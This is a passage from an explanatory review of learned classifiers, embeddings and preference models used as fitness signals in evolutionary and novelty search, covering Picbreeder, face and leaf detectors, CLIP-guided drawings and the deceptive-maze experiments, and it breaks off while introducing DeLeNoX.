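# Learned classifiers as the fitness signal in open-ended evolutionary search

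## Evolutionary search, classifiers and open-endedness

An evolutionary algorithm is a search procedure that imitates breeding. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats. The rule that assigns the scores is the fitness function. In engineering it is usually a formula, such as the distance a simulated robot walks before it falls over. But nobody can write a formula for some goals, such as making a picture that looks like a butterfly, even though most people can recognize one. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried using trained models to score candidates for such goals. Many of these models are classifiers, which give an input a score for each of a set of classes. A learned evaluator is any trained model whose output serves as fitness.

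The older remedy is to ask a person. On Picbreeder, a website that opened in August 2007, a visitor looks at fifteen small images, selects between one and fourteen that they like and presses Evolve. The program replaces the images with fifteen offspring of the chosen ones. A slider sets how much the offspring differ from their parents. Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011), in *Picbreeder*, explain that visitors can publish results they like and that anyone else can then continue breeding from them, a step called branching. The ten tags that users most often attached to published images, all of them bred rather than drawn, include "Face", "Fish", "Bird" and "Ghost".

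A trained model could choose the images instead, and it would judge millions where a person judges a few hundred. It is unclear whether the search would still arrive at fish and ghosts that a person recognises. It is a separate question whether the search would keep finding new things after that.

### One generation

Each generation in Picbreeder starts with fifteen genomes, each describing a small network. A fixed procedure, called the encoding, turns each genome into an image. In the next step, called selection, a visitor picks the images whose genomes may reproduce. If the visitor picks two, those two in effect score 1 and the other thirteen score 0. The program itself has no description of a face or a fish to score images against. It then mates and copies the chosen genomes and mutates the results, for example by changing a connection weight or adding a node, until it has fifteen new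 genomes to draw.

Takagi (2002) surveys about 250 papers in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* and defines this kind of system as evolutionary computation with a human in place of the fitness function. The coarsest rating a judge can give is to choose a candidate or not, and in other systems judges rate candidates on a scale with more levels.

Putting a classifier in the visitor's place changes one term. If *g* is a genome, *R*(*g*) the image that the encoding makes from it, and *s* the classifier's score for a wanted class, then

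fitness(*g*) = *s*(*R*(*g*)).

Mutation remains random, so a single fitness score is the population's only source of information about the goal. The search therefore favours anything that raises the score, regardless of why it does so.

A second difference, which matters more the longer a search runs, is that human judgement can change along the way. The survey *Evolutionary Generative Models* (Correia, Baeta and Martins, 2024) separates static fitness, where the same candidate always gets the same score, from dynamic fitness, where the score can change during the run, and counts human judgement as dynamic. For example, a person who has bred nine butterflies may well pass over the tenth, while a classifier with fixed weights would give it the same score as if it had come first.

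### Pictures from small networks

Picbreeder's genomes describe compositional pattern producing networks (CPPNs). Kenneth Stanley introduced CPPNs in *Compositional pattern producing networks* (2007), and many later experiments with evolved images also use them. A CPPN is a function from position to colour. For each pixel, it takes the coordinates *x* and *y* and the distance *d* from the centre, and outputs a hue, a saturation and a brightness. Each node in the network adds up its weighted inputs and applies one function to the sum. Picbreeder's nodes use sine, cosine, Gaussian, sigmoid and identity functions.

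A made-up example with two working nodes shows what this does to a picture. Let

brightness = sin(4*y* + 2*e*^(−*x*²)).

The sine repeats as *y* grows, so the image has horizontal stripes. The Gaussian term *e*^(−*x*²) is largest in the middle and takes the same value at *x* and −*x*, so every stripe has a bump at the centre and the left half mirrors the right. A mutation that changes the 4 to an 8 doubles the number of stripes across the whole picture. Another mutation might add a cosine of *d*, which produces a set of rings. Researchers call such encodings indirect because one small change to the genome makes an orderly change everywhere in the image.

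The alternative to a CPPN is a genome that lists every pixel. Secretan and colleagues quote a calculation by the artist and researcher Jon McCormack that there are about 9.5 × 10^1,444,943 possible images at 500 by 400 pixels and 24 bits of colour. Nearly all of them look like static. CPPNs steer the search toward symmetry and repetition before any selection, but not as far as recognisable things. When Secretan and colleagues evolved CPPNs with random selection, for about as many generations as users typically spent, they got structured patterns that resembled nothing in particular. The fish and faces that users evolved therefore owe a good deal to the users' choices.

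NEAT (neuroevolution of augmenting topologies), the algorithm that breeds the networks, starts with very small ones and makes them more complex by adding nodes and connections over the generations. The average published Picbreeder image came from a network of about 50 nodes and 147 connections.

### What a classifier learns, and what its confidence means

A neural network classifier starts with arbitrary weights, and training adjusts them until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of examples as closely as possible. *Finding Creativity in an Artificial Artist*, by Norton, Heath and Ventura, describes a small-scale example in DARCI, a system that makes images. Visitors to a website gave images adjectives such as "gloomy" and could remove adjectives that the system had wrongly attached. For every adjective sense with at least fifteen positive examples, the researchers trained a separate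 network that used 102 measurements of colour, light, texture and shape to predict whether the word applied. At the time of the paper, they had 211 such networks, with about 33 positive examples each on average.

That procedure doesn't define gloom, so the network for "gloomy" learns whatever separates the images people called gloomy from the ones they said were not. If most of the gloomy examples happen to be dark, the network may rely almost entirely on darkness, since nothing in the labels would push training toward other features.

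Classifiers that choose among many classes usually end in a step called softmax. The network computes a raw score *z* for each class and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

*p*(class *i*) = *e*^(*z*ᵢ) / (*e*^(*z*₁) + *e*^(*z*₂) + … ).

The largest share, which people read as the classifier's confidence, depends on how that class's raw score compares with the others. With three classes and raw scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first class gets 67%. If the other two scores fall to −2 and −3, its share rises to 98%, although its own raw score has not changed. Adding 5 to all three original scores leaves its share at 67%. High confidence can thus mean strong signs of the wanted class or merely an absence of signs of the other classes. Since the shares must add up to 1, a classifier with no "none of these" option divides its whole confidence among the classes it has, even when the input is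 noise.

A classifier's confidence can still work as a probability. If the classifier is right about nine in ten of the new photographs to which it gives 90% confidence, then 90% is an accurate estimate for photographs of that sort. Evolved images come from a different source, and a search that selects for high scores also favors the unusual inputs on which the score is highest. Accuracy on ordinary photographs therefore tells us little about accuracy on the images the search produces.

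Many of the searches use a classifier's embeddings instead of its class scores. An embedding is one of the lists of numbers that the network computes on the way from pixels to class scores, used as a description of the input. A program can measure how alike two inputs are by, for instance, the straight-line distance between their embeddings. Moving a picture of a dog a few pixels to the left changes a large share of its pixels but barely changes a good embedding. With embeddings, a search can reward closeness to an example that fits none of the classes, or distance from everything the search has already made. Which inputs count as close depends on the network's training. The embedding may omit a difference that never helped with the training task, so two images that look quite different to a person can have similar embeddings.

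### Search that is meant not to finish

Open-ended search is meant to keep producing new and interesting things without a final goal. Researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike processes in software and other media, call it open-ended evolution and took the ambition from biology. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) describe life on Earth as a single run of a single algorithm that has kept producing new things for billions of years. The evolutionary algorithms people write typically run for a few days at most and then either converge on a solution or get stuck. Stanley et al. argue that even algorithms built for variety "run out of steam pretty fast".

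Selection is part of the explanation. The textbook chapter *Open-ended Neuroevolution* points out that engineers use small populations and strong selection to get an answer quickly, which soon causes the population to cluster around the most promising candidates. Natural evolution has huge populations and weak selection, so variation that is useless today can survive until it becomes useful.

The space also runs out. The chapter describes a deliberately simple experiment by Lehman and Miikkulainen, in which individuals live on a grid of 401 by 401 cells and inherit only a position and a probability of changing it. The population spreads until it fills the grid. Occasional catastrophes that spared five random individuals left a population about 50% more prone to change, so it spread again faster. But the catastrophes added no cells to the grid. A search can get better at filling the kinds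 of places its world contains without ever creating a new kind.

Researchers have built many artificial worlds in the hope of producing richer evolution. Some, like Tierra, evolve computer code, while others make simulated creatures compete. In 1992 Mark Bedau introduced "activity statistics" to measure how open-ended such a world is, and Alastair Channon's world Geb met the test's highest standard. Stanley and colleagues were still unsatisfied, because creatures learned to chase each other or grow faster but did little else that excited an observer. They suspect that judgements of innovation always depend on a point of view, so that gears on a bicycle, for example, are an invention only where there are hills and somebody wants to climb them.

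If that is right, an automatic search for interesting things must be given a point of view, and a model trained on human labels or choices is an easy way to supply one. Designers have used such models to reward results that resemble a wanted class, to reward results that differ from earlier ones (a trained version of the novelty search algorithm), and to keep the best example of each of many classes, as the MAP-Elites algorithm does with hand-chosen categories.

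Picbreeder gives some reason for caution about any fixed standard. Its top-rated images had an average of 0.37 top-rated children, compared with 0.09 for images across the site, so the ratings were informative about which images to breed from next. Yet most top-rated images had parents outside the top-rated group, and a program that bred only from the highest scorers would have discarded those parents. Woolley and Stanley later examined how fixing an objective in advance can harm a search in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*.

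### Tired judges and the first trained substitute

Evolutionary search guided by human choice began with Richard Dawkins's biomorphs of 1986, insect-like line figures that a user could evolve by picking favourites. *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991) extended the method to textures and animations by mutating the mathematical expressions that produced them. User fatigue limits such searches to ten or twenty generations in practice, according to Takagi. Populations must also be small, because a screen holds only so many pictures and a listener can compare only a few melodies from memory.

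Sharing the work among many people helps only if they don't have to agree. The Living Image Project, an earlier website, pooled its visitors' votes and needed 300 of them to make each new generation. After 14 months and 8,346 votes, it had completed 25 generations. Picbreeder let each user start from any published image and evolve it independently, and by August 2010 it had over 7,500 published images. The average image had taken about 20 generations in its final session and about 151 counting its ancestors. Only about 2% of the 763 top-rated images had needed 20 generations or fewer. Seven years in, according to Stanley's slides on *The Picbreeder Experiment*, the collection held almost 10,000 images from more than 1,000 users, which is a lot for volunteers to produce but far fewer than a computer could.

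Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994) made the first well-known attempt to train a replacement for the human evaluator. In *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, they tried to learn one user's preferences from interactive sessions and then evolve similar images without human input. They compared five neural network architectures. According to Norton and colleagues, the training data came from ordinary breeding sessions, with the images a user selected serving as examples of good ones, and the network took every pixel as input.

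In their abstract, they promise to analyse both successes and shortcomings, but later writers have mostly focused on the shortcomings. Norton and colleagues call the success minimal, and Machado, Romero and colleagues report that the results disappointed Baluja's team too. Correia and colleagues credit the work with "partial success" and blame poor generalisation, since the network could not tell apart the different features that made images striking and so could not guide the search properly. The ratio of training data to input size alone makes this unsurprising. Twenty generations of fifteen images yield 300 judgements, while a colour image of only 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 numbers. A huge number of rules would fit 300 judgements on inputs of that size, and few of them would have much to do with the user's taste.

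Takagi also doubted the project, because he thought it unlikely that anyone could build a complete model of something as personal as taste. He preferred to leave the person in the loop as a black box. His objection applies most to models of a single person, and less to a classifier for butterflies, where most people agree on the labels and far more labels can be collected. Work on individual taste has continued, with better networks. McCormack (2020) trained convolutional networks, which are designed for images, on an artist's own past ratings, and built them into a tool that suggests new candidates similar to the artist's highly rated ones or lying between them.

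## Rewarding candidates for resembling a chosen class

The most direct way to use a trained model in a search is to pick a class, such as leaves, and give each candidate a fitness that rises with the model's score for that class. This is a likeness reward, and it has three main forms. The first uses the class probability *p*(*c*|*x*), a classifier's estimate of the chance that an image *x* belongs to class *c*. The second uses the similarity between the candidate's embedding and the embedding of a target, which may be an example picture or, with some models, a phrase. The third uses the score of a model trained to reproduce people's preferences between pairs of candidates.

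Two studies from the universities of Coimbra and A Coruña show the first form in unusual detail. According to *Evolving Art*, Romero and colleagues had concluded by 2003 that a user's preferences were hard to learn, and proposed using a classifier trained to detect faces instead. Machado, Correia and Romero did this about ten years later in *Expression-Based Evolution of Faces*. *Evolving Figurative Images Using Expression-Based Evolutionary Art*, by Correia, Machado and colleagues, then extended the method to lips, breasts and leaves.

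### From examples to offspring

To train the detector for their leaf search, Correia and colleagues took pictures of leaves from Caltech-256, a public collection of labelled photographs, and from web searches, and marked where the leaf was in each picture. Their negative examples were pictures without leaves, some from the same collection and some from random image searches. They built the breast detector in a similar way, but for faces and lips they used detectors that other researchers had already trained.

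The researchers then trained the detectors, all of which were Haar cascades. These compare the brightness of neighbouring rectangles within a small window of the image. A cascade is a series of stages, each of which combines several comparisons into one number. If the number falls below the stage's threshold, the detector rejects the window and moves on to the next window. A window that passes every stage counts as a detection. For leaves, the researchers asked for 30 stages, each of which had to keep at least 99.9% of the positive examples and could let through at most 50% of the negative ones. If every stage only just meets those targets, the whole cascade keeps about 97% of the leaves (0.999³⁰) and lets through roughly one negative window in a billion (0.5³⁰).

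Then the evolutionary loop starts. The genomes are mathematical expressions in *x* and *y*, as in Sims's system, and the encoding evaluates an expression at every pixel to get a greyscale image. The program:

1. creates 100 random expressions and draws their images;
2. runs the detector on each image and converts the result into a fitness;
3. selects parents by fitness;
4. recombines parts of their expressions and mutates the offspring, with a 5% chance of mutation at each node;
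5. repeats from the drawing step for 100 generations.

### Turning a yes or no into a grade

A detector normally outputs only whether the object is there. If that output were the fitness, every candidate would score 1 or 0. At a pass rate near one in a billion, all 100 images in the first generation would score 0, and an image that failed at the last stage would be no more likely to reproduce than one that failed at the first. Selection would pick parents by chance, which Correia and colleagues describe as essentially a random search. Even after a lucky detection, a clear leaf would score no higher than a barely detected one.

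Visitors to Picbreeder also give yes-or-no answers, but their searches make progress because a visitor always picks something. On a screen of fifteen blurs, they choose the one that looks most like a fish, so their standard changes with the population, while a detector's threshold is fixed after training.

The remedy was to use numbers that the cascade computes on the way to its answer. If an image passes *n* stages, and *dᵢ* is the largest margin by which it clears the threshold of stage *i*, then

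fitness = 10*n* + (1 × *d*₁ + 2 × *d*₂ + … + *n* × *dₙ*).

An image that passes three stages with margins of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 30 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 31.2. An image that passes four stages with a margin of only 0.1 at each scores 40 + 1.0 = 41. With margins of this size, the number of stages passed decides the ranking, and the margins separate images that passed the same number. Machado and colleagues found the formula by trial and error and present it as one of several that might work.

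The detector accepts an image once it has passed every stage. At that point *n* is at its maximum, but the margins can still increase, so the search keeps favouring images that clear the thresholds by more.

### What the detectors accepted

In the first study, Machado and colleagues used three off-the-shelf face detectors and a population of 50. The second study covered four kinds of object and used a population of 100. Both teams ran each search 30 times, then looked through the results to decide which runs had produced something resembling the object.

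| Detector | Population | Runs with a detection | Runs with a resemblance, in the researchers' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, first detector (C1) | 50 | 30 of 30 | 5 |
| Faces, second detector (C2) | 50 | 30 of 30 | 4 |
| Faces, third detector (C3) | 50 | 30 of 30 | 5 |
| Faces, second study | 100 | 30 of 30 | 6 |
| Lips | 100 | 30 of 30 | 5 |
| Breasts | 100 | 30 of 30 | 4 |
| Leaves | 100 | 30 of 30 | 4 |

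Every run met its detector's criterion, but the researchers were satisfied with about 16% of runs in each study. The larger population may have helped a little with faces, but the difference between 6 runs in 30 and 14 in 90 could easily be due to chance.

The last column depends on the researchers' own taste, as they say themselves. They had a stake in the answer and used no outside panel. Still, some of the recognition was spontaneous. Several co-workers saw the comic-book character Wolverine in one of the faces, and other faces looked like African masks. A stricter or more generous judge would change the 16%, but it is hard to imagine one who would raise it to 100%.

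In the other runs, the search had found patterns that the detector accepted but that didn't look like the object, an early case of what researchers now call fooling images. Correia and colleagues tested some of the non-faces on widely used commercial detectors, which also accepted several of them, so the weakness wasn't limited to one piece of software.

Machado and colleagues also scored each run with the two face detectors that had not guided it. The scores of C1 and C2 rose together whichever detector guided the run, while C3 gave high scores only in its own runs. The researchers conclude that C3 is more robust and less likely to accept things that are not faces. However, C3's runs produced face-like images 5 times in 30, the same as C1's, so in this small sample C3 was no harder to fool when the search was guided by its scores.

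*Evolving Figurative Images* attributes this to the detectors having been built for a different job. A face detector is meant to find every face, even in bad light or against a cluttered background, so developers train it on examples of all these conditions. It then responds even when only a few facial features are present. A search needs just one good face, so it could use a detector trained only on clear, iconic examples, even if that detector missed most real faces. This suggestion is sensible, but the researchers had not tested it. They also proposed adding the failures to the training set, which would change the fitness function each time the classifier was retrained.

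Successful runs tended to produce exaggerated images. The leaves looked like logos and the lips like caricatures of lips. Correia and colleagues wonder whether this is the "Peak Shift Principle" from experiments on animal learning. An animal that has learned to respond to one stimulus and ignore a similar one often responds most strongly to a third, which differs from the ignored stimulus in the same way as the rewarded one does, but by more. They say this interpretation needs more testing, but a simple calculation shows why a classifier's score would have the same effect.

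### Distinctive and typical

Suppose that a single number *x* describes each item. Among wanted items, *x* follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, written N(1,1). Among all other items it follows N(−1,1), and the two groups are equally common. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an item with value *x* is wanted depends only on the ratio of the two densities:

*e*^(−(*x*−1)²/2) / *e*^(−(*x*+1)²/2) = *e*^(2*x*),

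so that

*p*(wanted|*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−2*x*)).

This is the logistic function of 2*x*, which always increases with *x*. The density of wanted items peaks at *x* = 1 and falls on both sides.

| *x* | Class probability | Density among wanted items, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.0003 |

The most typical wanted item scores 0.88. An item at *x* = 5 scores 0.99995, although only about one wanted item in 30,000 lies that far out. A search that maximises the score will therefore move past the examples and continue for as long as the encoding can produce larger values of *x*.

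The classifier in this example is perfect. If an item from one of the two groups turns up at *x* = 5, it really is about 22,000 times as likely to be wanted as unwanted. But the classifier estimates the probability that an item came from the wanted group, and the search uses that probability to score how good an example the item is. Class probability measures what sets a class apart from the alternatives, not how common an item is within the class, because Bayes' rule divides that out.

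Suppose every item also has a second feature, *y*, which follows N(0,1) in both groups. Since *y* doesn't help to separate the groups, it drops out of the ratio, and an item at *x* = 1 and *y* = 50 still scores 0.88 although neither group contains anything like it. Selection pushes *x* outwards and lets *y* drift. These effects closely resemble the two kinds of result in the evolved images. A search that exaggerates a feature people also use to recognise the object produces a caricature, but the result may be unrecognisable if the classifier ignores the features that people rely on.

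How strongly the search favors higher scores also depends on the selection method. In tournament selection, the program draws two candidates at random and the one with the higher score reproduces, so the item at 5 always beats the item at 1. In roulette-wheel selection, the chance of reproducing is proportional to fitness, so the item at 5 is only 14% more likely to reproduce than the item at 1 (0.99995 against 0.88). The item at 6 has almost no advantage over the item at 5.

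Image generators show a similar effect. Diffusion models make pictures by gradually removing noise, and a technique called guidance pushes each picture towards a chosen class, with a strength *w* that the user sets. In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) analysed guidance on exactly this pair of distributions and proved that, for large *w*, almost all samples end up beyond √*w*. A strength of 100 would put them above 10, nine standard deviations from the average wanted item. Diffusion models have no population or breeding, so the theorem doesn't carry over directly to evolution, but it does show that a strong push towards a class can produce extreme examples even when the underlying model is exact.

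Real classifiers are far more complicated than a logistic function of one number, but many behave the same way on inputs far from their training data. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023) note in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that networks built from ReLU units, a very common type, almost always give such inputs high confidence. To prevent this, they add an extra class whose raw score comes to dominate the others as an input moves away from the data.

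The alternative is to model the class itself. *Generative Robust Classification* (2022) contrasts ordinary classifiers, which learn the boundary between classes, with generative ones, which learn *p*(*x*|*c*), the distribution of inputs within each class. If *p*(*x*|*c*) were the fitness function in the example above, it would be highest at *x* = 1 and the search would stop there. But a generative model is much harder to learn than a boundary, because it must account for everything about leaves, including what they share with other objects.

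### Matching a picture or a caption

Embeddings offer another way to give the search a place to stop. The usual measure is cosine similarity. If **a** is the candidate's embedding and **t** the target's, the fitness is

(**a** · **t**) / (|**a**| |**t**|),

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With an example picture as the target, no candidate can score higher than the example itself, so exaggeration doesn't pay. *PromptEvolver* (2026) describes a search of this kind in which the genomes are written prompts. An image generator turns each prompt into several pictures, and the fitness is their average similarity to the target picture. The average is necessary because the generator makes a different picture from the same prompt each time. A single example is a narrow goal, though. A photograph of one leaf also has a background and a camera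 angle, and nothing in the score separates these from the leaf.

With a text target, the user can name the class. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, has one network that embeds images and another that embeds text. *Seeding Diversity into AI Art* (2022) reports that its training set contained 400 million pictures with accompanying text. Training adjusted both networks so that a picture and its own text had similar embeddings. The trained model can score any picture against any phrase, so *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (2026) calls it a "visual judge". The user can therefore skip the first two steps of the loop, collecting examples and training a classifier.

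Tian and Ha (2021), in *Modern Evolution Strategies for Creativity*, used the same search with both kinds of target. Each genome set the corners, colour and transparency of up to 200 triangles, with ten numbers per triangle. To copy the *Mona Lisa*, they scored each drawing by comparing it with the painting pixel by pixel, and to depict a phrase, they scored it by its CLIP similarity to the phrase. With 50 triangles, the copy took 10,000 steps, while 2,000 were enough for a phrase. Repeated runs on one phrase gave very different pictures, as expected when many drawings fit the same words.

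Tian and Ha averaged the CLIP score over random crops of each drawing to keep it from fitting CLIP too closely. A pattern that scores well only in one exact position then loses its advantage. Adding more triangles did not always help. With 200, the picture for a long sentence about Google's headquarters improved, but the one for "a picture of Tokyo" was poor. Tian and Ha suspect that too many overlapping triangles are hard to arrange. As in the face studies, the researchers themselves judged the quality of the pictures.

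Chu (2021), in *Evolving Evocative 2D Views of Generated 3D Objects*, applied the method to solid shapes. The shapes come from the "superformula", an equation for a closed curve with six parameters:

*r*(*φ*) = ( |cos(*mφ*/4)/*a*|^*n*₂ + |sin(*mφ*/4)/*b*|^*n*₃ )^(−1/*n*₁).

Here *r* is the distance from the centre in direction *φ*. If *a* and *b* are 1 and the three exponents are 2, the bracket is cos² + sin² = 1 and the curve is a circle. Changing *m* alters how often the outline repeats around the centre, and changing the exponents makes it pinched or spiky. Two such curves, one for each angle on a sphere, define a surface using 12 numbers. Three more numbers set the direction from which a virtual camera views it.

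A genetic algorithm with a population of 40 evolved all 15 numbers together. For each genome, the program built the shape, rendered it from the chosen direction and used CLIP to compare the picture with a caption such as "a photo of" the target object. It selected parents by roulette wheel and mutated at a rate of 0.1. Other runs used the same encoding but took the score from a conventional classifier's output for one class.

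The results included shapes that suggested an elephant's head and a record player. Often, Chu writes, "the target is only clear at highly specific angles". This happens because the fitness depends on a single picture and the genome controls the camera's position. A shape that resembles an elephant's head from one side and nothing from the others can therefore get a full score. Chu welcomed this because he was interested in anamorphic art, which becomes recognisable only from a particular viewpoint. An engineer who wanted a usable model of an elephant would have to score several views. The paper shows a selection of pictures and gives no failure rate.

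More recent work on 3D objects has a better check. In *EvoCAD*, Preintner, Yuan and colleagues (2025) evolved short programs that describe mechanical parts. In each generation, a vision-language model described six candidate objects from their rendered images, and a second language model ranked the descriptions three times by how well they matched the user's request. Each object's average rank determined its chance of becoming a parent. With the paper's settings, the best-ranked object gets about 41% of the draws and the worst about 3%, however close they are in quality.

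The benchmark includes the true shape of each part, which the search never used, so the researchers could test whether selecting parts for resembling the request also made them more like the true object. When GPT-4V did the writing and describing, the share of parts with the right number of holes started below that of two earlier methods and overtook both after the second generation. It ended at 82.4%, against 80.5% for the better of the two. With GPT-4o it reached 87.2%, although that model was ahead before any selection. Overlap in volume with the true object was around 70% for all the methods. Fitness tracked real quality on at least one measure, but the search ran for only four generations, which left little time for parts to evolve that scored well without being accurate.

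### Learning a score from choices

Some goals have no class name or good example, but people can still say which of two candidates they prefer. Hornby and Bongard (2012), in *Accelerating Human-Computer Collaborative Search through Learning Comparative and Predictive User Models*, stored such choices as a network of arrows from preferred designs to rejected ones. If a user prefers A to B and B to C, the program infers that they prefer A to C, so a few choices yield many training pairs.

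They compared two ways of using these pairs. The first trained small neural networks to take two designs and predict the winner. The second sorted the designs into layers, gave each layer a fitness value and trained networks to predict that value. In both cases, an evolutionary algorithm ran for 25 generations on the model's judgements before showing the user another screen of designs. The task was to draw a square from four connected lines, with fifteen designs on the screen, and each method had 250 attempts. Ordinary interactive evolution came within 1% of a perfect square in 2.8% of attempts. Predicting a fitness value raised this to 46%, and predicting the winner of each pair raised it to 84%. One likely reason is that the layers impose an order on designs the user never compared.

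The user in these experiments was a program with a formula for squareness, so its judgements did not vary through fatigue or changes of mind. The networks also received line lengths and angles as input, nearly the same quantities that the formula uses. A person's taste in pictures would be much harder to learn, as Baluja's team found, and the obvious answer is more data. *Half-order Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (2025) describes several scores that other teams trained on human preferences between generated pictures. One of them, HPSv2, was trained on 798,000 choices, more than 2,500 times as many judgements as twenty generations of fifteen images provide. These choices come from many people, so the score represents a kind of average taste.

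In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms*, Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2025) used such scores to evolve the random noise from which a diffusion model starts a picture. With 16 candidates and 15 steps on each of 200 prompts, their best genetic algorithm reached an average top score of 1.61 on ImageReward, another preference model, compared with 1.41 for random search with the same budget. The gap was much larger for the median candidate, which scored 1.38 with the genetic algorithm, close to the top score, and 0.38 with random search. It is less clear whether people would have preferred the evolved pictures, because the comparison relies on the same scores that the search maximised.

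As the median rose, the genetic algorithm's population lost variety. The spread of its scores, which Jajal and colleagues use as a rough measure of diversity, started high but soon collapsed, and the search improved only slightly after that. SNES, an evolution strategy that samples each generation afresh around a moving centre, started more slowly but kept a moderate spread and went on improving for longer. Neither method's fitness rewards a candidate for differing from the rest of the population, so a near-copy of the current best picture scores about as well as the original.

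## Rewarding candidates for differing from earlier ones

Novelty search scores a candidate only by how much it differs from earlier ones, regardless of how close it comes to a goal. Lehman and Stanley (2008) introduced the algorithm in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*. Their longer paper, *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), tested how much its success depends on how it measures difference. Neither paper used a trained evaluator. Researchers turned to trained models to measure difference in pictures and other raw data, where no short formula captures what a person would call a new kind of thing.

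### Novelty as distance

The program first reduces each candidate's behaviour to a list of numbers called the behaviour description. For a robot in a maze, the list can be the two coordinates of the place where the robot stops. Two robots with different controllers have the same description if they stop in the same place, so the program rewards a new genome only if it leads to a new outcome.

The program also keeps an archive of candidates that were highly novel when they appeared. To score a new candidate *x*, it looks through the archive and the current population for the *k* candidates whose descriptions are closest, *μ*₁ to *μₖ*, and averages the distances:

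novelty(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, *μ*₁) + dist(*x*, *μ*₂) + … + dist(*x*, *μₖ*)].

Suppose robots in a corridor have stopped at 10, 11, 12 and 40 metres, and *k* is 2. A robot that stops at 13 metres has its nearest neighbours at 12 and 11, so its novelty is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. A robot that stops at 25 metres scores (13 + 15)/2 = 14 and is much more likely to reproduce. Once it and its offspring have stopped at 24, 25 and 26 metres, another robot that stops at 25 scores only (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5.

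Lehman and Stanley set *k* to 15 and used a population of 250. A candidate entered the archive if its novelty exceeded a threshold, which started at 3. The program lowered the threshold by 5% if 2,500 evaluations passed without a new entry, and raised it by 20% if more than four candidates entered in that time. Every candidate also had a 0.1% chance of entering regardless of its novelty.

### The maze experiment

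Lehman and Stanley used NEAT to evolve a neural network that controlled a robot for 400 time steps. The robot had six sensors for the distance to the nearest wall and four that indicated the direction of the goal. They built two mazes with dead ends that run towards the goal, so a robot stuck in a dead end can be close to the goal in a straight line but have no way through. In the harder maze, the route to the goal first leads much further away from it.

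They compared three ways of choosing parents, using the same NEAT settings for all three. The first used a conventional fitness, a constant minus the robot's final distance from the goal. The second used novelty, with the robot's final position as the description of its behaviour. The third gave every robot a random score. Each method had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run. A robot that stopped within five units of the goal counted as a solution.

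| Parents chosen by | Medium maze: runs solved | Medium maze: average evaluations | Hard maze: runs solved | Hard maze: average evaluations when solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | not given |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Random score | 21 of 40 | not given | 4 of 40 | not given |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than random selection. Novelty search solved the maze almost every time, although its score did not depend on the goal. Once robots had stopped in all the dead ends, stopping there was no longer novel, and the remaining new places lay along the real route. Novelty search also found simpler solutions. In the medium maze, its networks averaged about 25 connections, compared with 67 for the conventional search.

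Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes to mislead a search that heads for the goal, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary problems. When the researchers removed two outer walls from the hard maze, a robot could wander into the empty space outside, where every slightly different direction led to a new stopping place. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs and the conventional search in 2, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

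### What counts as different

The unenclosed maze shows how much the behaviour description matters. The same formula, the distance between stopping places, measured difference well when all the places were inside the maze but poorly when most were outside.

Further tests in the enclosed hard maze showed that the search can tolerate imprecise or very long descriptions of a robot's behavior. Lehman and Stanley laid a grid over the maze and gave every robot that stopped in the same square the same description. They tried 24 grids, with 40 runs each. Only the two coarsest grids slowed the search noticeably, and even with a grid of four by four squares it took about 117,000 evaluations on average, roughly three times as many as with exact positions. The search also did about as well as before when the description recorded 200 positions along the robot's path, or 400 numbers.

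They then described each robot by its distance from the goal, and only 11 of 40 runs solved the maze. Every place on a circle around the goal gets the same value, so a robot in a dead end can make one on the far side of the maze look familiar, even if the second robot has found the way through. A grid also merges different places, but only neighbouring ones. A description can therefore be coarse and still work, as long as it doesn't merge outcomes that lead to different places later.

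A programmer can quickly think of a suitable description for a maze. Pictures are harder to describe, and comparing them pixel by pixel works badly. For example, an archive might hold three images of 100 by 100 pixels, where each pixel is either black (0) or white (1). One image is all white, one has a black left half, and one is a frame of static in which a coin toss decided each pixel. The two new candidates are another frame of static and an image in which only the top left quarter is black. For simplicity, *k* is 1, so novelty is the distance to the nearest archived image.

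The straight-line distance between two such images is the square root of the number of pixels that differ. New static differs from any image in about half of its 10,000 pixels, which gives a distance of √5,000, or about 71. The image with the black quarter differs from the all-white image in 2,500 pixels, a distance of 50, so static scores higher. Even with a thousand frames of static in the archive, the next frame would score about 70.

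Now suppose a trained network has learned to describe an image by four numbers, the average brightness of each quarter. The all-white image becomes (1, 1, 1, 1), and the image with the black quarter becomes (0, 1, 1, 1). Every frame of static becomes roughly (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), because the random pixels average out.

| Candidate | Novelty by pixels | Novelty by embedding |
|---|---|---|
| New frame of static | 71 | about 0.03 |
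| Image with one black quarter | 50 | 1 |

The embedding reverses the ranking. The first frame of static would have scored well in it too, but the second scores almost nothing. However, the same averaging also turns a fine black-and-white checkerboard into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A checkerboard would therefore score almost nothing after static, although a person would call it a different kind of picture.

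### Learning the distance during the search

A trained network's features depend on its training data, and a search for novelty soon produces things unlike that data. Liapis, Martínez and colleagues (2013) address this in *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* by retraining the network on what the search has found. Their system, DeLeNoX, designs spaceships for arcade games.

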